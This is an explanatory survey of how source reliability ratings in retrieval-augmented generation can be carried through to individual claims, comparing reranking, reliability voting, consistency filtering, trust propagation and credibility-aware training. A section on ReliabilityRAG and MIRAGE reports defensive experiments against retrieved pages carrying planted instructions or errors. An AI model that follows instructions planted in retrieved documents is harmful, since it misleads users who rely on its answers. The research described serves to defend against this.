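# Carrying trust in sources through to individual claims in retrieval-augmented generation

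## What it means for trust in a source to reach a sentence

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program that produces text one word fragment at a time from patterns it picked up in training. A RAG system first searches a collection of documents for relevant material, then passes what it finds to the model, which uses it to write the answer. Developers adopted the design because it gives a model recent, specialised or private information without retraining, and because a reader can check the answer against the documents. The name dates from 2020, but *Forgotten History or Test-of-Time?* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to question-answering systems that research groups entered in the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) between 1999 and 2007. Those systems already reformulated a question, fetched passages, and extracted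 and checked an answer.

The documents come from sources of uneven quality, and whoever runs the system often knows something about the differences. A source is the person, body or site behind a document. A *trust signal* is any label, score or record that shows how far one can rely on a source or document, as distinct from how relevant the document is. A *claim* is a single statement in an answer that can be true or false on its own. The problem is how to make a trust signal on a document affect the particular claims the model writes from it. Many systems don't do this. *Trusting Sources and Machines* (2026), a project aimed at intelligence analysts, starts from the complaint that current RAG pipelines often cannot rigorously assess the uncertainty in their sources and outputs, or convey it to a reader.

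### A closed footbridge

Suppose a user asks when a certain footbridge closed, and the system finds three documents.

| Document | Reliability of its source | Year of closure given |
|---|---|---|
| City record | 0.9 | 2019 |
| First blog | 0.6 | 2021 |
| Second blog | 0.6 | 2021 |

A reliability of 0.9 means that when this source gives a date of this kind, the date is right nine times in ten. Most of the sources give 2021, but the most reliable one gives 2019. The table doesn't show whether the two bloggers found the date separately or one copied it from the other. How much evidence the second blog adds depends a good deal on this independence.

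A good answer would be something like "The footbridge probably closed in 2019, according to the city's record, though two blogs give 2021." Whether "probably" is the right word, and even whether 2019 should come first, depends on how one combines the three ratings. The answer should not just say "The footbridge closed in 2021", with no hint that a better source gives 2019.

### Where knowledge of the source disappears

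A passage can lose its link to its source before anyone asks a question. Most systems search passages rather than whole documents, so an indexing program first cuts each document into chunks. A chunk of the city record that reads "the crossing closed to pedestrians in March" may not identify the city. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes this problem in a collection of research papers, where a paragraph may give no sign of which paper it came from. The original search found only 30.6% of the paragraphs it needed. Indexing every paragraph together with its paper's title raised that figure substantially. The experimenters changed only the text used for ranking, and left the writing model's prompt and the way it displayed documents as they were. Source information can therefore improve the search without being passed on to later steps.

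Some indexing methods merge documents as well as cutting them. *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) prompts a model to fuse fragments of several documents into one text, state a repeated fact once, and note the sources "where appropriate". The prompt also tells the model to note contradictions, so the merged text would probably keep the dispute over the footbridge, but it might not show that two blogs gave 2021. Losing that detail matters little if one blogger copied the other, but nobody can check whether that happened after the documents are merged.

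Next, systems commonly rewrite the user's question so that it makes sense on its own, filling in pronouns and missing context from the conversation. This rewrite could drop the word "official" from a question about the official closing date. Some newer designs guard against this by turning conditions such as date or document type into hard filters. Zhao and colleagues trace this technique to the structured queries of older search research.

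The system next compares the query with each chunk, usually by converting both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the closest matches and ranks them. Standard pipelines rank by this similarity alone (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026, *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*), so a clinical guideline and an AI-generated post on the same topic can score about the same. Older, mature search engines screened for authoritative sources and audited the whole pipeline, but according to Zhao and colleagues, RAG has not yet built in such safeguards as systematically.

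Next the system joins the top documents and the question into a single prompt. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, write the standard procedure as

y = LM([x, D_x])

where x is the user's input, D_x the set of documents retrieved for it, the square brackets mean "placed one after the other", LM is the language model and y the answer. There is no term for the source. A system that used reliability to rank the documents loses the number at this point unless someone writes it into the prompt. All that remains of it is the choice of documents and perhaps their order.

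When writing, the model can blend several documents and its own memory from training into one sentence. A label in the prompt may or may not affect what it writes. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found in *What Counts as Evidence?* that models equally good at identifying the more reliable source differ greatly in whether doing so changes their choice.

The last step is citing, when the system attaches references to its sentences. A reference number looks the same whether it leads to a city archive or a hobbyist's blog. The usual tests of citation quality don't help much either. They measure how far a passage supports a claim, and *Cited but Unused* (2026) argues that this is uninformative about provenance, the record of where the answer actually came from.

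### Relevance, reliability, support and truth

Part of the difficulty is that people use words like "quality" and "credibility" for four different properties. Relevance is a relation between a document and a question, and all three footbridge documents are highly relevant. Reliability describes a source's record over many statements. Support is a relation between a document and a claim. Each blog fully supports "the footbridge closed in 2021", because that is what the blogger wrote. The probability that the claim is true depends on all the evidence, including documents that contradict it. An answer can therefore be wrong even if it cites a relevant document that fully supports its claim and passes every citation check.

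The organisers of a 2020 TREC competition on health misinformation had to separate usefulness, correctness and credibility because they wanted to reward search systems for finding correct and credible pages as well as pages on the right topic. The questions concerned COVID-19, for instance whether gargling salt water prevents it. According to NIST's *Proceedings* (2020), assessors first judged whether a document was useful for answering the question. If it was, they recorded any specific answer it contained and judged its credibility. The assessors' instructions from the TREC Health Misinformation Track (2020) told them to ignore correctness and credibility when judging usefulness, because a searcher who doesn't know the answer may find a wrong document useful. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) defines the track's harmful documents as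 those that are both useful and incorrect, which leaves out irrelevant falsehoods that do little damage because nobody builds an answer on them.

RAG research doesn't always keep the properties separate. The credibility label in Pan and colleagues' benchmark starts from a document's relevance level, drops if the document is old, and then takes the lower of that result and the source's reliability. A low label can therefore mean an off-topic page from an excellent source, a stale page, or a page of invented news on the topic. The difference may not matter for a model that only has to decide what to use, but it matters for how a sentence is worded. An answer should leave out the off-topic page but might mention a relevant report from a doubtful source, with a caveat.

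### A precedent from intelligence work

Intelligence services faced the same confusion long before language models. During the Second World War, British naval intelligence developed a rating system, now known as the Admiralty Code, which NATO adopted. Each report gets a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information. Dragos's *STANAG 2511* reproduces the definitions from a NATO standard of January 2003. The letters run from A, a "tried and trusted" source, to E, one that has proved unworthy of any confidence, with F for a source nobody has used before. The numbers run from 1, confirmed by other sources, to 5, improbable, with 6 for information that offers no basis for comparison.

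The standard requires raters to consider the letter and the number independently. A report from a usually reliable source gets B2 if it is probably true and B6 if nobody can judge its truth. A rating of 1 also requires certainty that the information comes from a different source than what is already on file. If nobody can guarantee this, the highest rating is 2. Under this rule, the two bloggers could not confirm each other until someone had ruled out copying.

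People find it hard to keep the two ratings separate. Earlier studies reviewed by Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) found that raters mostly assign matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, as if the letter determined the number. In their own experiments, 74 intelligence analysts and 175 nonexperts saw reports with mismatched ratings. When asked how *trustworthy* the information was, both groups generally leaned towards the report with the better source. When asked how *accurate* it was, that preference disappeared, and in one comparison the analysts leaned the other way. The word "trust" seems to lead people to confuse the reliability of the source with the credibility of the information, which the code is meant to keep separate.

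The Admiralty Code covers raw reports. For finished text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which bind US intelligence agencies, require analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources in the text itself. They also fix the meaning of probability words ("likely" covers 55 to 80%) and forbid analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Confidence describes the basis for a judgment rather than the likelihood of the event, and a reader who sees "high confidence" and "unlikely" together could easily confuse the two.

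### Selection, strength and attribution

Trust in a source can affect an answer in three ways, and the model footbridge answer shows all of them. *Selection* is the choice of which claim to state, here 2019 ahead of 2021. *Strength* is how firmly the answer states it. Here the answer uses "probably", which is a hedge, a word or phrase that lowers a claim's stated certainty. *Attribution* is whom the answer credits, here the city's record for one year and two blogs for the other.

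A system can select sources well and still state a weak source's claim without qualification. Suppose we remove the city record and one of the blogs, so that the system finds only one post, from a source rated 0.6, that gives 2021. The reranker that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested multiplies each document's similarity score by a number for its type of source, 0.90 for government and 0.50 for a blog. This can push a blog below a government page, but it can't change the order when there is only one document. The post's similarity score falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and it still ranks first. The model receives it and may well write "The footbridge closed in 2021", the same sentence it would have written from a city record with that date. An evaluation like theirs wouldn't catch the problem, because they measured which documents were retrieved, not what a model wrote from them.

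A stricter method could discard every source rated below, say, 0.7. The system would then have no source to write from, and the user would get either no answer or one based only on the model's training. Neither method produces the answer a careful librarian would give: "One blog gives 2021, but there is no official record to confirm it." The model might still hedge if the post reads like a blog, but that hedge would come from the post's style, and the 0.6 rating would have no effect on it.

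A sentence can also signal the strength of a claim without attributing it, or the reverse. "The footbridge may have closed in 2021" gives the reader no way to find out what the doubt is about. "According to a local blog, the footbridge closed in 2021" leaves the reader to decide how much to trust the blog, which hardly anyone can do without already knowing it.

### Four views, three disagreements

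There are four main views on how a trust signal should get from the document to the claim. The first is to settle trust before the model writes, by filtering or reranking the documents or resolving disagreements among them, so that the prompt contains only material fit to state. The second is to put ratings next to the documents and train the model to act on them, as in the credibility-aware generation of Pan and colleagues. The third, which is more invasive, is to build the signal into the network, so that text from a weak source carries less weight in the model's internal computation. The fourth is to leave the writing model unchanged and use separate software to match claims to documents, compute a probability for each claim from the ratings, and adjust or label the wording. A system can combine these, for example by filtering out known fabricators, labeling the remaining sources, and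 checking the finished claims with separate software.

The disagreement between them is largely about three questions of fact. The first is whether models act on the trust cues they recognise. If they do, or can be trained to, labels in the prompt may be enough; otherwise, there is a stronger case for changing the network or calculating outside it. The second is whether anyone can trace a sentence to the sources that shaped it. The outside calculation depends on this most, because a probability worked out from the wrong documents is no guide to whether the claim is true. The third is whether the wording conveys the signal to a reader who can use it. If readers treat "probably closed in 2019" and "closed in 2019" alike, hedging doesn't help them, and these methods can do little more for them than pick the right year.

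## The case for settling trust before the model writes

The simplest precaution against an unreliable document is to keep the model from reading it. A RAG system can filter out low-rated documents, rank better sources higher so that they fill the limited space in the prompt, or take a vote among sources. Some of these methods use a language model to read documents one at a time, but a formula that an engineer can read determines which sources to trust.

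Settling trust before the model writes works with any model, including one a company rents and can't retrain. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave the same reranked documents to six models, from GPT-5 down to the small open model Mistral-7B, and all six answered more questions correctly. An engineer can also recompute a score by hand to see why one page ranked above another, which is much harder when the choice happens inside a neural network.

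A further reason is that instructions about sources often have little effect. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. In one experiment, they listed trusted web domains in the prompt and told the model to prefer them when searching. The share of citations to those domains rose only from 12% to 21%. A hard filter would have raised it to 100%, but might have left some questions unanswered.

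### Where the scores come from

The easiest score to compute is a fixed number, or prior, for each type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon used 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated text, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They chose these numbers by judgement rather than by fitting them to data. A retired bridge engineer's blog gets the same 0.50 as a careless one. The scheme also depends on accurate labels. A false page with a spoofed government label gets 0.90, and an AI-generated page whose origin is hidden gets 0.35 instead of 0.30.

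Outside ratings distinguish between individual publishers. Journalists at NewsGuard, a rating company, score news sites from 0 to 100 on criteria such as transparency and error correction. But *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found NewsGuard scores for only about 16% of posts that contained a link. Many of the other links may not have led to news, but much of what a RAG system retrieves isn't news either, including city records and local blogs. Media Bias/Fact Check also rates outlets, but *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how AI models treat news brands, describes its ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

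A language model could fill the gaps by rating the outlets, but it has biases of its own. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared models' ratings with NewsGuard's. Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, every model tested misclassified right-leaning ones as unreliable substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones.

A system can also estimate reliability from how often a source agrees with the others. This needs no outside rater, but it goes wrong when sources copy each other's mistakes.

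The remaining option is feedback on past answers. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for data owners who keep their own documents. After each answer, the system estimates how much each retrieved document contributed. It adds that amount to the source's reliability score if the answer was right and subtracts it if the answer was wrong. A good source can therefore lose points because the model misread it. The system does leave scores unchanged when the answer doesn't use the documents at all.

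The scores are stored on a public blockchain, where anyone can trace each change and no single administrator can quietly alter them. *TrustRAG* (2026) uses a similar public record, but has validators vote secretly on document quality. Such records protect a score from tampering, which is useful when the owners don't trust each other, but they don't make a mistaken score more accurate.

None of these scores guarantees that a particular statement is true. A source rated 0.9 still gets one date in ten wrong, and a score based on past behaviour will be too high if someone hacks the source's account.

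### Multiplying similarity by a prior

Source-aware reranking, which Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested, is about the simplest way to use a score:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s_d)

Here q is the query, d is a document, sim is their similarity, s_d is the document's source type, and λ is the prior for that type. The system fetches the 15 most similar documents and keeps the five with the highest product of similarity and prior. It starts with 15 because reordering only the five most similar could not bring in a better document.

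Suppose the city record on the footbridge is tersely worded and matches the question less well than the blogs do. With the reliabilities from the earlier example as priors, the scores could look like this:

| Document | Similarity | Reliability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| City record | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| First blog | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Second blog | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

The city record moves from last place to first. Its trust score of 0.9 is one and a half times a blog's 0.6, so it stays ahead unless the blog's similarity is more than one and a half times the record's. If the record's similarity were 0.55, its product would be 0.495 and the first blog would rank above it. Whether the better source ranks first therefore depends partly on how a clerk phrased the entry. And a system that passes five documents to the model would include all three anyway, in a different order.

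The experiment used ten questions and 120 health documents, including ten misleading ones written for the test. Precision at 5, the share of the top five results that are relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. A result counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, regardless of source, so precision here doesn't measure whether the results were true. A reliability prior probably improved precision because the on-topic documents in this collection tended to come from highly rated types of source.

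The share of misleading documents in the top five, the more direct measure of harm, changed much less, from 32% before reranking to 28% after. For two of the ten questions, it doubled from 20% to 40%. The misleading documents had accurate labels such as "AI-generated", which should have made them easy to rank lower. The experimenters ran no significance test on so few questions and call the results exploratory, which seems right.

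The benefit also depends on how far apart the priors are. On four of the questions, precision rose from 0.50 to 0.80 with the original priors, but only to 0.55 when the gap between the best and worst sources was reduced to 0.25. Someone who cautiously sets the priors close together because there is little evidence for them may get hardly any benefit.

### Voting by estimated reliability

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes RA-RAG, a system that searches each source separately instead of ranking all documents in one list. The model writes one answer per source, using only that source. If an answer doesn't match the documents, a checking program replaces it with "I don't know". The system then groups answers that mean the same thing, adds up the weights of the sources behind each group, and chooses the group with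 the largest total.

The weights come from agreement on a set of test questions:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. Take a weighted vote on each question and treat the winning answer as correct.
3. For each source i, compute ŵ_i, the share of its answers that match the winners, ignoring questions where it gave no answer.
4. Set its new weight to v_i = N·ŵ_i − 1, then repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

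N is the number of sources, which is also the largest number of different answers they could give. A source that picks at random among N answers is right 1/N of the time, so its weight is zero. A source that does worse than chance gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it gives.

For the footbridge, N is 3. The city's weight is 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7, and each blog's is 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8. The year 2019 gets 1.7 and 2021 gets 1.6, so 2019 narrowly wins. A simple majority vote would have given 2021.

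This result depends on N, a setting that has nothing to do with the evidence about the bridge. With these reliabilities, the city wins only when N is below 3⅓. Suppose we add a fourth source to the database that has nothing on the footbridge. It casts no vote, but it raises N to 4, so the city's weight becomes 2.6 and each blog's 1.4, and 2021 wins by 2.8 to 2.6. Hwang and colleagues mention that one can limit N to a manageable size. If we set it to 2, because only two years are in dispute, the city wins by 0.8 to 0.4. The vote also gives only a winner. Calculating the probability of each year requires a different rule, which belongs to the fourth view.

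Hwang and colleagues tested the method on artificial sources. In one test they used nine, some right 90% of the time and the others only 10%. These are the accuracies for the small model Llama 3 8B on questions from Natural Questions, a standard collection of search queries:

| Unreliable sources, out of nine | Standard RAG | Majority vote | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
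| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% |

With seven unreliable sources, RA-RAG did as well as a vote that used the true reliabilities. Agreement picked out the good sources even though they were heavily outnumbered, probably because each unreliable source drew its false answer at random from a list of nine, so false answers rarely matched each other, while true answers always did. But errors on the web often spread by copying. If both bloggers took 2021 from the same forum post, they would confirm each other, and if this happened often, their weights would rise at the expense of the city's.

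The method also did fairly well on three real sources, two politicians and an account on X. It estimated their reliability at 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, compared with 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738 from fact-checking. However, news outlets had covered many of the sources' claims. Hwang and colleagues accept that specialised topics offer too few references for cross-checking, and a footbridge is probably one of those topics.

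To avoid making a model call for every source, RA-RAG queries sources from most to least reliable and stops once four have returned a relevant answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

### Choosing a consistent set

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) gives reliability a much smaller role. The model first answers the question from each document separately. A second model, trained to detect contradictions, compares every pair of answers. The system then looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, called a maximum independent set. If several sets tie for largest, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents. The first model writes the final answer from that set.

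In the footbridge example, the city record contradicts both blogs, and the blogs agree with each other. The two blogs therefore form the largest consistent set, and the system discards the city record even if it ranks first. If there were only one blog, the two sets would be the same size and the system would keep the city record.

A version for larger collections uses the scores more directly. It repeatedly draws small groups of documents, choosing each document with probability proportional to its weight, and checks whether the groups' answers agree. If it drew pairs from the three footbridge documents, about 18% would contain only the city record and 33% only blogs. The other 49% would contain both, leaving the model to settle the conflict itself.

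Favouring the majority makes more sense against the attacker Shen and colleagues had in mind, who gets a page or two into the search results. They prove that the chance of the chosen set containing a corrupted document shrinks exponentially as the number of retrieved documents, k, grows. They assume that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, that the contradiction checker rarely errs, and that its errors are independent.

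Among other conditions, the guarantee requires that the checker wrongly report a contradiction between two honest documents less often than μ/m, where m is the number of honest documents and μ is a constant below one half. If two out of ten documents are corrupted, this error rate must be below about 6%, and if four out of twenty are, below about 3%. The guarantee gets stronger with more documents, but the checker must also make fewer errors. In simulations with a 5% error rate of this kind, corrupted documents almost never got through until they made up about three in ten or seven in twenty.

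The defence works well in experiments. GPT-4o-mini answered 77% of questions about recent news correctly with standard RAG, but only 49% when the top-ranked document contained planted instructions. With ReliabilityRAG, the figures were 76% and 70%. However, the guarantee covers only tampering and assumes that honest documents mostly agree, so it doesn't protect against two bloggers who sincerely repeat the same mistake.

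*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also puts agreement ahead of reputation, but it filters single sentences, whereas Shen and colleagues filter documents. A sentence's score depends mainly on how many sentences from other documents support it. The website's rating deliberately counts for little, so that no single trusted source can override broad disagreement. If the remaining sentences conflict too much or come from too few sites, the model answers from memory. When half of the retrieved passages contained planted errors, the method raised GPT-4o-mini's factuality score from 53.9% to 83.4%. When all of them did, the score was 78.0%, compared with 39.9% for standard RAG, mostly because the system ignored the passages.

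Designers of these systems disagree about whether one reliable source should outweigh several less reliable ones. Weighting reliability heavily protects against a popular rumour, while weighting it lightly protects against an authority that has made a mistake or lost control of its website. Which risk is greater depends largely on whether the less reliable sources are independent, which none of these systems checks directly.

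### Spreading scores over a graph

User feedback will only ever cover a small part of a large collection. Li and Chen's system, TrustPropRAG, spreads it to the rest. It links documents that support each other or share a source, and also those that contradict each other, then finds the trust scores τ between 0 and 1 that minimise

Σ_support w_ij(τ_i − τ_j)² + Σ_contradict w_ij(τ_i + τ_j − 1)² + λ_f Σ_rated (τ_i − y_i)²

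The first sum pulls the scores of supporting documents together. The second pushes the scores of two contradicting documents towards adding up to 1, so that they can't both be highly trusted. The third pulls the score of each document that has feedback towards its rating y_i, which is close to 1 for a good document and close to 0 for a bad one. The weight w_ij is the system's confidence in a link, and λ_f sets how much the feedback counts.

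Without feedback, the three footbridge documents have no single solution. A score of 1 for the city and 0 for both blogs fits perfectly, but so does the reverse. If one user marks the city record as reliable, and we take y as exactly 1, the city gets 1 and both blogs get 0. If the user marks either blog as reliable instead, both blogs get 1 and the city gets 0. The links show which documents should be trusted or distrusted together, and a single piece of feedback is enough to determine which group is trusted. A variant of PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages by their links, can spread trust in a similar way.

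TrustPropRAG then ranks each document by 0.6τ + 0.4s, where s is its similarity to the question, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the two terms are added rather than multiplied, a fully trusted document with a similarity of zero scores 0.6 and outranks a perfect match with no trust, which scores 0.4. Lu and colleagues, who also add a reliability term, ran into this problem. When their six sources held versions of the same documents with different amounts of error, their method raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 30.6% to 42.7%. When each source held different documents, accuracy rose only from 28.7% to 30.6%, because the system promoted pages from the most reliable source even when they were irrelevant.

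Li and Chen tested their system on three sets of 300 questions and planted false documents for half the questions. With feedback on 30% of the documents, the share of factual documents in the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%. They simulated the feedback from the known labels, but the method still helped when 40% of the feedback was wrong.

The test design also made the task easier. Two of the question sets had no source information, so Li and Chen invented some, putting true and false documents in separate groups. Feedback on one document therefore revealed a lot about the others in its group. Without these invented links, the share of factual documents on these two sets fell from 92% to 79%, still well above the 62% they got by using the same feedback without spreading it, so the graph does seem to help.

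### What happens to the score afterwards

These methods all change what is selected, and most discard the score before the model writes. RA-RAG returns an answer from the winning group whether it won by 1.7 to 1.6 or by 1.7 to 0. A reader would see "2019" in both cases, although the first calls for a hedge. Filtering can even make attribution worse, because the good footbridge answer mentions that two blogs give 2021, and the model can't report this if the system has removed the blogs.

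TrustPropRAG is an exception, because it writes each document's score into the prompt and instructs the model to rely more on documents with higher scores. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on one set of questions, standard RAG answered 28% correctly. Adding scores to the prompt raised this to 35%, reranking alone to 41%, and both together to 46%. The scores therefore helped the model choose, though less than reranking did. The test only checked whether the reply contained the right answer, so "2019" and "probably 2019" counted the same. MIRAGE also shows the model a score for each surviving sentence, but its evaluation measured whether the claims were supported, not how cautiously the model worded them.

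Defenders of these methods can reply that labels on individual sentences are less necessary if everything in the prompt is reliable enough to state. Filtering also doesn't rule out other measures, and Shen and colleagues point out that their filter can be combined with later steps.

Some evidence supports this reply. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to judge more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already checked. Web search helped only moderately. Summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised the models' scores by 233% on average, on a measure that gives each category of verdict equal weight. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, which the models were supposed to predict. The result therefore shows how well models do when the collection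 already contains the official answer, which is not the case for most collections.

The Icelandic service is a more realistic test. Experts flagged at least one source in 35% of the web-search answers they reviewed, nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged articles from the service's own vetted collection far less often, and only for being out of date. But those articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and the system often had to decline questions about current events. An old article from an excellent source easily passes a reliability filter, but a sentence based on it should still give its date.

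The reply is therefore most convincing where someone can vet the whole collection and keep it current, as a hospital might do with its treatment guidelines, and much weaker on the open web. Researchers compare CrAM, a method that changes the model's attention, with a baseline that excludes every low-scored document, but this exclusion can leave nothing to answer from. Reranking doesn't help either when someone plants false pages on a subject that few others have written about. If a system keeps a weak source so that it can answer, it still needs a way to make the sentence reflect that source's rating.

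## The case for telling the model and training it to listen

A system that keeps a weak source because it has nothing better can give the model the source's reliability rating along with its text. If the prompt puts "reliability 0.6" in front of the blog post, the model could write "One blog gives 2021" instead of "The footbridge closed in 2021". Models often fail to do this on their own, so supporters of the approach add fine-tuning, which here means training an existing model further on examples where a good answer depends on the labels.

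The best argument for this approach is that the model selects information, sets how strongly to state it and attributes it to a source all in the same sentence, so only the model can adjust all three together. A filter affects only the selection. Software that rewrites a finished answer to fit a confidence score can add "probably", but it runs too late to bring in the city record if the model left it out.

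The writer also has the documents themselves. If the first blogger quotes the council's closure notice word for word, including the date, the rating of 0.6 is too low for that post because it describes the blogger's usual posts. If the city record reads "closed 2019 (date uncertain)", 0.9 is too high. A formula that only multiplies or adds ratings leaves out both details, while a model that reads the label and the text together could take them into account.

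Labels also add only a few words per document, and if someone hacks a source's website, the operator can change the source's label the same day without retraining anything. Unlike filtering, though, this approach is hard to check by hand and may not work with rented models.

### Credibility-aware generation

An early and fairly complete version of the idea is credibility-aware generation (CAG), which Pan and colleagues published in 2024. The standard RAG formula has no term for the source, so they added one:

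y = LM([x, {[c_i, d_i]} for i = 1 to |D_x|])

The new symbols are d_i for a retrieved document, c_i for its credibility label and |D_x| for the number of documents. The label is high, medium or low, and it appears in the prompt just before the document as a phrase such as "High credibility of text". Since the label is ordinary text, someone could imitate it by writing the same phrase into a web page, and a real system would have to guard against that.

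The training examples came from existing question-answering and dialogue data:

1. Split the documents for each question into units of different sizes, from whole documents to single sentences.
2. Use a search model to score how well each unit matches the question, and convert the scores into high, medium or low.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled text and the correct answer, and ask it to explain the answer using both the content and the labels.
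4. Fine-tune a smaller model to produce that explanation from the question and the labelled text alone.

Pan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the correct answer in step 3 because they had found that it made poor use of the labels by itself. The labels in step 2 measured relevance, so the training did not cover the reliability of sources. The researchers hoped the model would learn a general habit of favouring text with high labels, whatever the labels measured.

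Source reliability came in only at the testing stage, in a set of 480 multiple-choice questions about the news. For each question, the experimenters mixed a real article with fake ones that language models had written to support a wrong option. Fake articles counted as having low source reliability and real ones as having high. These are the shares of correct answers when three articles in four were fake:

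| Model | No labels | Labels only | Labels and CAG training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18% | 21% | 44% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20% | 23% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 32% | 61% |

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the fake articles had pulled the untrained models below chance. Labels alone raised accuracy a little, and training raised it a lot, even though the labels now measured something new.

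However, much of that improvement may have nothing to do with labels. Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same questions without labels or explanations. When given labels at test time, this model got around 40% of the news questions right, close to CAG's 44%. The gap was much wider on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two documents, at 37% versus 51% for CAG. The labels there measured relevance, as they had in training. What CAG learned about using labels seems to have carried over only partly to source reliability.

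Pan and colleagues ran a cleaner test, keeping the documents the same and changing only the labels. On three sets of questions, they replaced the search model's labels with ideal ones, high for passages with the necessary evidence and low for everything else. The smaller CAG model's accuracy rose from 34% to 63% on the hardest set, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, but by only about one point on a set of ambiguous questions. The model clearly responds to labels, but it is easier to learn to use a label that marks where the answer is than one that shows how far to believe it.

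The three levels are also coarse. They may be enough to choose between a city record and a blog, but they can't separate a source that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time if both count as "high". When untrained models were given a scale from 0 to 9 instead, their accuracy fell in twelve of sixteen comparisons.

The main measure was whether the correct short answer appeared anywhere in the output, so hedges and attributions didn't count. There is therefore evidence that CAG improves selection but none that it improves wording. CrAM, which changes the model's attention, later used CAG as a point of comparison. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that models can identify the better source without this changing their choice, which suggests that newer models still have the problem CAG was meant to solve.

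### Describing the source without training

Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested where in the process information about a source helps most, using somewhat newer models and no fine-tuning. To build their dataset, CONFACT, they turned 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already settled into yes-or-no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found documents on both sides for 611 questions, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of those.

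The annotators also rated each source from 1 to 5, but they judged misleading sources trustworthy about 70% of the time even when Media Bias/Fact Check lists those sources as unreliable. In the main experiments, Ge and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check's own assessments in three ways. They removed documents from sources with low credibility, added a credibility score to each paragraph's relevance score when ranking, or placed a written description of the publisher next to each paragraph in the prompt.

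The table gives macro-averaged F1 scores for the 287 confirmed conflicts when the model answered directly. This metric weights questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no" equally. Accuracy would be misleading because a model that always answered "no" would be right 82% of the time.

| Use of source information | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
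| Filtering documents | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Weighting the ranking | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Description in the prompt | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |

Only the description helped all three models, by 2.7, 0.3 and 1.9 points. Filtering made almost no difference, and weighting made results worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that turning a description into a single score loses detail, and that the most credible source often doesn't have the most useful evidence. When they asked the models to reason step by step, adding descriptions raised the scores by 0.6, 3.4 and 4.5 points.

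This supports giving the information to the model that writes the answer rather than using it only at an earlier stage, but the gains are small, and with 287 questions a difference of two points could easily be chance. The descriptions made little difference to people, too. Four language-technology researchers who each judged ten claims were right 49.5% of the time without descriptions and 50.3% with them. CONFACT leaves open how much a model would gain from being trained on such descriptions.

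### What the training has to reward

That training can work only if the label carries information that the text lacks. The Brier score, which is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, shows why. Lower scores are better, so a Brier reward is the negative of the score.

Let T be 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false. Let L be the label, X everything else the model reads, and q the probability it states. Write p for the actual probability that the claim is true given both L and X. The average Brier score is then

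E[(q − T)² | L, X] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. The model therefore scores best by stating p, the probability of truth given the label and the text. If p would be the same without the label, a model that ignores the label scores just as well as one that uses it, so training doesn't favour using it.

Suppose half the claims in the training data come from sources that are right 90% of the time, and the other half from sources that are right 60% of the time. Whether the model learns to use the labels depends on how the rest of the data looks:

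| Training data | Best confidence (label 0.9 / label 0.6) | Brier score without the label | Brier score with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate labels, all documents in the same style | 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.1875 | 0.165 |
| Shuffled labels, all documents in the same style | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Accurate labels, style reveals the source | 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.165 | 0.165 |

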